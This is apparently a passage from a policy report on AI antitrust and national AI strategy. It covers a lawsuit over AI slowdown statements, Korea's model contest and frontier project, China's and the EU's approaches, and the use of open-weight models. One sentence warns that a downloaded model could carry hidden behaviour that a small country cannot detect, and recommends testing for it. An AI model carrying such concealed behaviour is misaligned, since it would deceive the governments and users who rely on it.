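Competition law can also hinder efforts to make AI safer. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

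The lawsuit looks weak if public statements are its only evidence. Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, and several chief executives can say similar things without agreeing to anything. American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a new rule, even one that would reduce competition. The subscribers would have a much better case if they found private promises to delay particular models.

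Such promises would be legally risky even with good motives. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the US Supreme Court that it had stopped its members from competing on price because cheap engineering was dangerous. The court ruled that the association couldn't defend the restriction by claiming that competition itself was harmful. An agreement between AI developers to release models more slowly could fail in court for the same reason.

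Other cooperation is much safer legally. Two developers that share a method for detecting biological weapons research, or warn each other about a security flaw, aren't restricting what they sell. Under a 1984 law, companies that notify the government of a joint research project and later lose a competition lawsuit over it pay only ordinary damages instead of the usual triple damages. If an illegal slowdown cost each of 50 million subscribers $1 a month, a year's damages would be $600 million, or $1.8 billion when tripled.

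Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, the Associated Press reported, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Both can be right, because companies may need a waiver to discuss timing but not to share testing methods. But even lawful talks can seem too risky to a company's lawyers. The FTC and the Department of Justice added to the uncertainty by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024.

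Most of the competition experts surveyed by the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber represents businesses, so the survey isn't neutral, but there are good reasons for the preference. Developers allowed to discuss when to release models could easily go on to discuss prices or customers. An exemption would also favour the companies taking part in the discussions, probably the three leaders, over smaller developers that would have to accept what they agreed.

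Guidance could say that sharing test results, incident reports and security flaws is acceptable, and that agreeing on prices or release dates is not. It would do little to help companies slow frontier development together, because that would require the kind of agreement the guidance rules out. Congress could instead impose the same waiting period on every frontier developer. The companies would then need no antitrust exemption, because obeying a law isn't an agreement between competitors.

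## What does the evidence imply for national technology strategy?

Industry ministries often pay to create the hubs that competition authorities worry have too much power. A government that wants capable AI developers at home can give a few large firms enough money to compete abroad, or it can spread its support more widely and accept that each recipient will work on a smaller scale.

Suppose a government can either give one team its whole budget, for a 60% chance of a competitive model, or split the money among five teams. If each of the five independently has a chance q of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)⁵. This is 41% when q is 10% and 67% when q is 20%, and splitting the money becomes the better choice when q is above about 17%. The decision depends on how quickly a team's chance of success falls as its budget shrinks. It probably falls steeply for a frontier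 model, because the fixed costs are so high, but it may hardly fall for a model that inspects welds.

This calculation leaves out the benefit of a second successful team, which would give customers a choice. It also treats the teams as independent, although a shortage of chips would hurt all five.

### What a hub does for a country

Lundvall and Rikap build on the economist Christopher Freeman's idea of a national innovation system, in which a country's ability to innovate depends on how well its firms work with one another and with universities and public laboratories. A hub can make this coordination easier. Twenty suppliers and laboratories would need 190 agreements to settle technical standards pair by pair, but only 20 if each dealt with one lead firm. Freeman attributed Japan's rise in electronics partly to the keiretsu, groups of companies connected by shared ownership and informal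 ties.

But if the lead firm fails, the 20 partners are left with no ties to each other. A mild version of this happened in South Korea, where the state research institute ETRI entered the national AI model contest in a consortium led by the company NC AI. Five months later NC AI was eliminated, and ETRI lost its place in the contest too.

A lead firm also has its own plans, which may not match the government's. That problem is most visible in China, where the hubs are largest.

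### Korea's contest

South Korea launched a contest in June 2025 to develop domestic foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt. The models were meant to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The Asia Business Daily put the initial support at about 200 billion won, or $150 million.

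| Date | Teams in the contest | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, NC AI | The science ministry selected five teams |
| January 2026 | LG, SK Telecom, Upstage | NC AI missed a performance threshold; Naver Cloud failed a test of originality |
| February 2026 | The same three and Motif | Motif, a start-up, joined through a second call |
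| August 2026 | LG, SK Telecom, Upstage | Motif went out |
| February 2027 (planned) | Two finalists | Each is due to get 1,000 GPUs for the year |

Naver Cloud had reused some trained weights from an outside model, according to Digital Today's *Government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project*. The rule against such reuse makes sense if the aim is to learn how to train a model from scratch, but less sense if the aim is a useful model, because reusing good weights saves a lot of money.

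Motif's exit was more controversial. Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that its model scored 47 on a combined benchmark run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. But the benchmark counted for only 25 of the 100 points, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth only 4 points in the final total. Kim (2026) gives the final totals as 70.6 for SK Telecom, 69.9 for Upstage, 69.0 for LG and 65.8 for Motif.

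Motif therefore lost 7.2 points to LG on everything else. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026) reports that the best and worst teams were 2.4 points apart in the expert assessment and 5 in the user tests. So Motif either came last or nearly last in both, or did badly on a second benchmark set by a Korean state agency.

The ministry says it values practical use as well as performance and that the teams had agreed to the criteria, which is a reasonable position. Motif asked whether the testers knew which company had made each model, which matters because a familiar name like SK Telecom could have influenced them. But Upstage, which is also a start-up, came second, so size alone didn't decide the result.

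### Korea's larger bet

By autumn the government had decided that the contest was too small. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that Ryu Je-myung, the science ministry's second vice minister, said the companies thought they would need to pool resources to compete at the frontier. The government will invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in equity in the new project, and companies must match that amount. About 3.9 trillion won of the public money is for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs, and 800 billion won is for training data.

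Parliament passed the budget on 2 December 2026, as 김 (2026) reports in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부*. The ministry planned to open applications straight afterwards and choose recipients around February, according to 이 (2026) in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모*. The project therefore has no participants or results yet.

Ten thousand GPUs are ten times what each team in the contest has, but still few for a frontier developer. Even if each GPU matched ten Nvidia H100s, the project would have less than 6% of the compute that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. In 안 (2026)'s interview, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*, Ryu says matching the richest American companies is unrealistic, and he hopes instead to come close to China's best open models.

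That target may not be worth pursuing, because anyone can already download those models. Korea would still gain trained engineers, a model whose training data it knows, and some protection in case Chinese companies stop publishing their weights. These benefits have value, but the government should compare the cost of building a model with the cost of adapting an existing open one.

The larger project also increases the risk of favouritism. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament he had first considered giving it to the contest's two finalists. He switched to an open call and to equity because giving so many GPUs to particular companies would look like favouritism, as 서 (2026) reports in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition member of parliament, put the total at 16 trillion won, including 11 trillion from private investors, and warned that one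 group could gain a monopoly. Equity gives the public a share of any profits, but it doesn't spread the GPUs more widely.

If the frontier model succeeds, it could also hurt the smaller developers. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to use the frontier model once it exists. The two finalists' models would then be second choices, even though they had won their contest.

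Korea will still depend on foreign chips in the meantime. More than four fifths of the frontier funding is for Nvidia hardware. The official AI Action Plan, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), warns that reliance on foreign processors creates supply risks. It calls for at least 50,000 government GPUs by the end of 2028 and phased purchases of Korean AI chips up to 2030. Korea has only about 3% of the world market for non-memory chips, and the plan aims for 10% by 2030. Foreign clouds are less of a problem for the contest, because it leases its GPUs from Korean companies.

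### China's large firms and open models

China's 2017 national AI plan aimed to make the country the world's centre of AI innovation by 2030. The science ministry then chose Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek to lead national platforms for self-driving cars, smart cities, medical imaging and speech. All four were already large, so this part of the policy strengthened existing hubs.

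Several of China's best open-weight models have nevertheless come from companies outside that list. Grogan traces DeepSeek to the investment firm High-Flyer and Zhipu to Tsinghua University. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, is another newcomer. China has thus gained more independent developers of strong models than Korea or the EU, but the choice of champions in 2017 doesn't explain this. A large domestic market, many trained researchers and rich private investors are more likely causes. The newcomers also aren't entirely separate from the old hubs, since Alibaba owns part of Moonshot.

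China's more recent policy puts more weight on adoption. The State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines, issued in August 2025, aim for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. They also encourage open-source development. The government has also pressed large state enterprises to adopt AI, which gives developers customers with a lot of money and data, including State Grid, a hub in the patent network. State investors also created an AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) in January 2025.

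Open weights limit the power of any one Chinese developer over the others, but publishing them does not give more organisations the chips needed to train the next model.

Lundvall and Rikap argue that Alibaba and Tencent strengthen China's global position but also challenge the state's ability to steer the economy. The two companies have privileged access to Chinese data but organise research far beyond China's borders. The state has since shown that it can restrain them. It stopped the stock-market listing of Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant in November 2020 and fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in April 2021.

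Restraining a company is easier than directing its research, though. Officials can block a listing in a day, but they need the company's own engineers to tell them which research is promising. Authority is also divided within the government. Lundvall and Rikap note that Beijing sets the general direction, while provinces have some freedom in how they carry it out.

China has large cloud providers of its own, so its main foreign dependence is on chips and the machines that make them. DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on Nvidia chips. American export controls have since given Chinese developers a strong reason to use Huawei chips, but Chinese factories still can't match TSMC's most advanced production. Freeman himself didn't think a self-sufficient innovation system was realistic for a country that was catching up.

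### Europe's shared computers

The EU mostly funds computing facilities that many organisations can apply to use. The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 covered at least 13 "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer with training and technical advice. Start-ups and small companies can apply for free computing time. By October 2025, 19 factories were planned. The Commission also wants up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, ten times as many as Korea's frontier project. It set out to raise €20 billion for them from public and private investors.

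Judging by patents, this approach suits the EU's industry. The EU has more owners of AI patents than Japan (2,693 against 2,092), but they hold only about 6 patents each, compared with 17 in Japan. Santarlasci and colleagues also find that five countries account for almost 83% of the EU's AI patents, and Germany alone for 42%. A single European champion would leave out most of these owners, and member states would argue over where to base it.

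Sharing computers may not be enough to connect EU member states. Santarlasci and colleagues tested how well AI knowledge travels inside the EU with a gravity model, which predicts how often one country's patents cite another's from factors such as size, specialisation and distance. Belonging to the EU made no significant difference once they allowed for each country's AI capability. Companies in two member states are therefore not much more likely to learn from each other than companies elsewhere that are as skilled and as close together. The data end in 2023, before the first AI factories, so they don't show whether the factories solve this problem.

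So far the programme hasn't produced a frontier developer. Europe's best-known AI company, Mistral, has grown mostly on private money, including €1.3 billion in 2025 from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. Even with the programme, Europe still depends on American hardware. JUPITER, the German supercomputer behind one of the factories, runs on about 24,000 Nvidia chips. A start-up that trains its model on a public machine usually needs a commercial cloud to serve customers, and the three largest cloud providers are American.

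| | Korea | China | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main method | A contest, then one large investment | Chosen platform leaders, state funds, adoption targets | Shared supercomputers |
| New developers | Upstage and Motif gained compute, but Motif is out | Several, mostly from outside the 2017 list | Help for many small users, no frontier developer |
| Existing hubs | SK Telecom and LG remain in the contest | Alibaba and Tencent are developers, clouds and investors | Less direct support |
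| Foreign chips | Heavy dependence on Nvidia | Falling, but not gone | Heavy dependence on Nvidia |
| Foreign clouds | Low for the contest | Low | High once a product is on sale |

### Does public compute reduce concentration?

Supporters of public compute say it lets universities and small companies compete with organisations that own data centres. That depends on who gets the compute, and Korea is a useful test because the recipients are known.

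At first the contest helped outsiders. GPU support in 2025 went to Upstage, NC AI and LG, according to Inven Global's *Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research*. Motif later got the equivalent of 768 Nvidia B200 GPUs, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif And Trillion Labs Apply For Additional Call For 'National AI' Project*. In the second half of 2026 each remaining team has about 1,000 GPUs, which would cost around 40 billion won to rent for six months, more than most start-ups could pay.

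SK Telecom and Naver Cloud received no GPUs from the programme in 2025 because the government had chosen them to lease GPUs to it. The programme therefore gave business to two of the largest companies while providing public compute to their smaller competitors.

SK Telecom also leads one of three groups that will run a free national chatbot, alongside Kakao and KT. The service's 2027 budget is 250 billion won, enough to rent about 2,000 B200s, according to 서 (2026) in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입*. This makes SK Telecom a supplier, a contestant and an operator in three related public programmes. Naver Cloud lost its place in the contest but won a state project for a cybersecurity model in September, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026). Each award may have been fair, but together they keep public money going to companies that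 were already hubs.

The frontier project will probably make the distribution of GPUs much more uneven. The inverse of the HHI gives the equivalent number of equal recipients, which is 3 when three teams have 1,000 GPUs each. If one project gets 10,000 GPUs in 2027 and the two finalists get 1,000 each, the project has 83% of the total and the number falls to 1.4. The new chips are also faster, so measuring computing power instead of GPUs would bring it closer to one. The number would be higher if several companies shared the 10,000 GPUs, which the ministry hasn't ruled out.

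Public compute can reduce concentration worldwide while increasing it at home. If Korea's project produced a model as good as the best Chinese ones, customers everywhere would have one more supplier, even if every other Korean developer had given up. A ministry should decide whether it wants less concentration worldwide or at home, because a policy for one can work against the other.

Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wants the government to publish its GPU allocation rules early and reserve some GPUs for small companies and universities. He also thinks public bodies should buy AI services from Korean start-ups instead of building their own chatbots, to give the start-ups a first customer they can show to others. Buying has an advantage over selecting champions because a hospital and a tax office can choose different suppliers. But public buyers often prefer companies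 with a long record, so buying could still favour the same hubs unless the contracts are small enough for newcomers.

### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments can't afford even Korea's project. They could pool their money, and ten countries that each contributed $500 million would have more than the Korean government is investing. The hard part would be agreeing on a site, who may use the chips and who owns the result. A country that paid in without guaranteed access would depend on a foreign government instead of a foreign company.

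Building on open-weight models is cheaper, and they trail the best closed ones by only a few months. NEDO, Japan's industrial research agency, funds a project of this kind, described in *独自映像データを活用した防犯ドメイン特化VLM基盤モデルの研究開発*. The company Asilla will turn its roughly eight million security camera recordings of unusual events into about 1.5 million pairs of descriptions and questions with answers, and use these to further train two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The smaller version, with 4 billion parameters, will run on a local server, so it won't need a foreign cloud.

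Asilla's advantage is its recordings, which Alibaba doesn't have. The Korean contest rejected Naver Cloud's model because it reused outside weights, while Japan is paying a company to do so. The Japanese approach seems better value for a specialised product.

Grogan argues that open weights also give a government more control, since a supplier can't withdraw a model the government already holds. The withdrawal of Fable 5 supports his argument, because foreign customers lost the model through an American decision they had no say in. But a downloaded model doesn't improve by itself, and its developer may not publish the next version. It could also contain hidden behaviour that a small country lacks the experts to find, so some of the money saved on training should go to testing.

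A few countries have scarce technology they can bargain with. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. Taiwan has TSMC, and Korea has two of the three main makers of the fast memory in AI chips. This gives them power by Emerson's definition, because the buyers have few alternatives.

Using that power is difficult because the supplier is usually a private company that loses money if its government holds back exports, and because larger countries put pressure on whoever controls the scarce input. The Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, largely because the United States wanted it to. A modest request from Korea, such as a guaranteed place in the queue for chips, is more credible than a threat to stop supplying memory, because stopping would hurt Korea's own economy.

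Korea may already have benefited from its position. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 GPUs to the country. Nvidia wants to sell chips anyway, but it also buys memory from Samsung and SK, so it has a strong reason to stay on good terms with them. Up to 50,000 of the GPUs were for the government, and roughly four fifths were for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver, which were already among Korea's largest companies.

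### What a map can tell a ministry

A ministry can find weak points in a collaboration network by deleting one organisation from the map and counting how many others lose their connection to the rest. In the invented network of ten organisations, deleting hub A leaves its four small partners with no ties. If deleting one company did the same to a region's laboratories, officials could fund links to another organisation before that company got into trouble.

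A map can also show which organisations work on similar things but never work together. Some will have good reasons, such as rivalry or secrecy, so officials should ask them why before paying them to collaborate.

Maps of research topics can suggest where a country might specialise. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted about 494,000 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics. They treated two topics as related when the same people tend to write about both. A country specialises in a topic if the topic's share of its papers is above the world average. For each topic k in which a country didn't yet specialise, they then calculated

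density = Σⱼ eⱼφⱼₖ / Σⱼ φⱼₖ,

where φⱼₖ is how closely topics j and k are related, and eⱼ is 1 if the country already specialises in j and 0 if it doesn't. If a topic has three neighbours with relatedness 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the country specialises in the first two, the density is 0.9.

Countries were much more likely to gain a specialisation in the next decade where the density was high. Japan, for example, is strong in robotics, so by this evidence it would find it easier to specialise in a neighbouring topic than in machine translation. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a country could promote a topic by first developing neighbouring topics.

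That may be good advice, but their data don't test it. Researchers may move into neighbouring topics without any help, in which case a subsidy would fund moves they would make anyway. Or public money may make the most difference in distant topics, because nobody would enter them otherwise. The data also stop in 2021, before ChatGPT changed what most of the field works on.

To find out whether a subsidy works, a ministry needs to know what the recipients would have done without it, which it can estimate if it gives small grants to many companies. If 1,000 companies apply for GPU time and the best 200 get it, officials can compare those just above the cut-off with those just below, which were nearly as good. Korea's contest had only four teams left in the second round, too few for this comparison. Motif missed the cut by 3.2 points, but its later results could have many causes besides the GPUs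 it didn't get.
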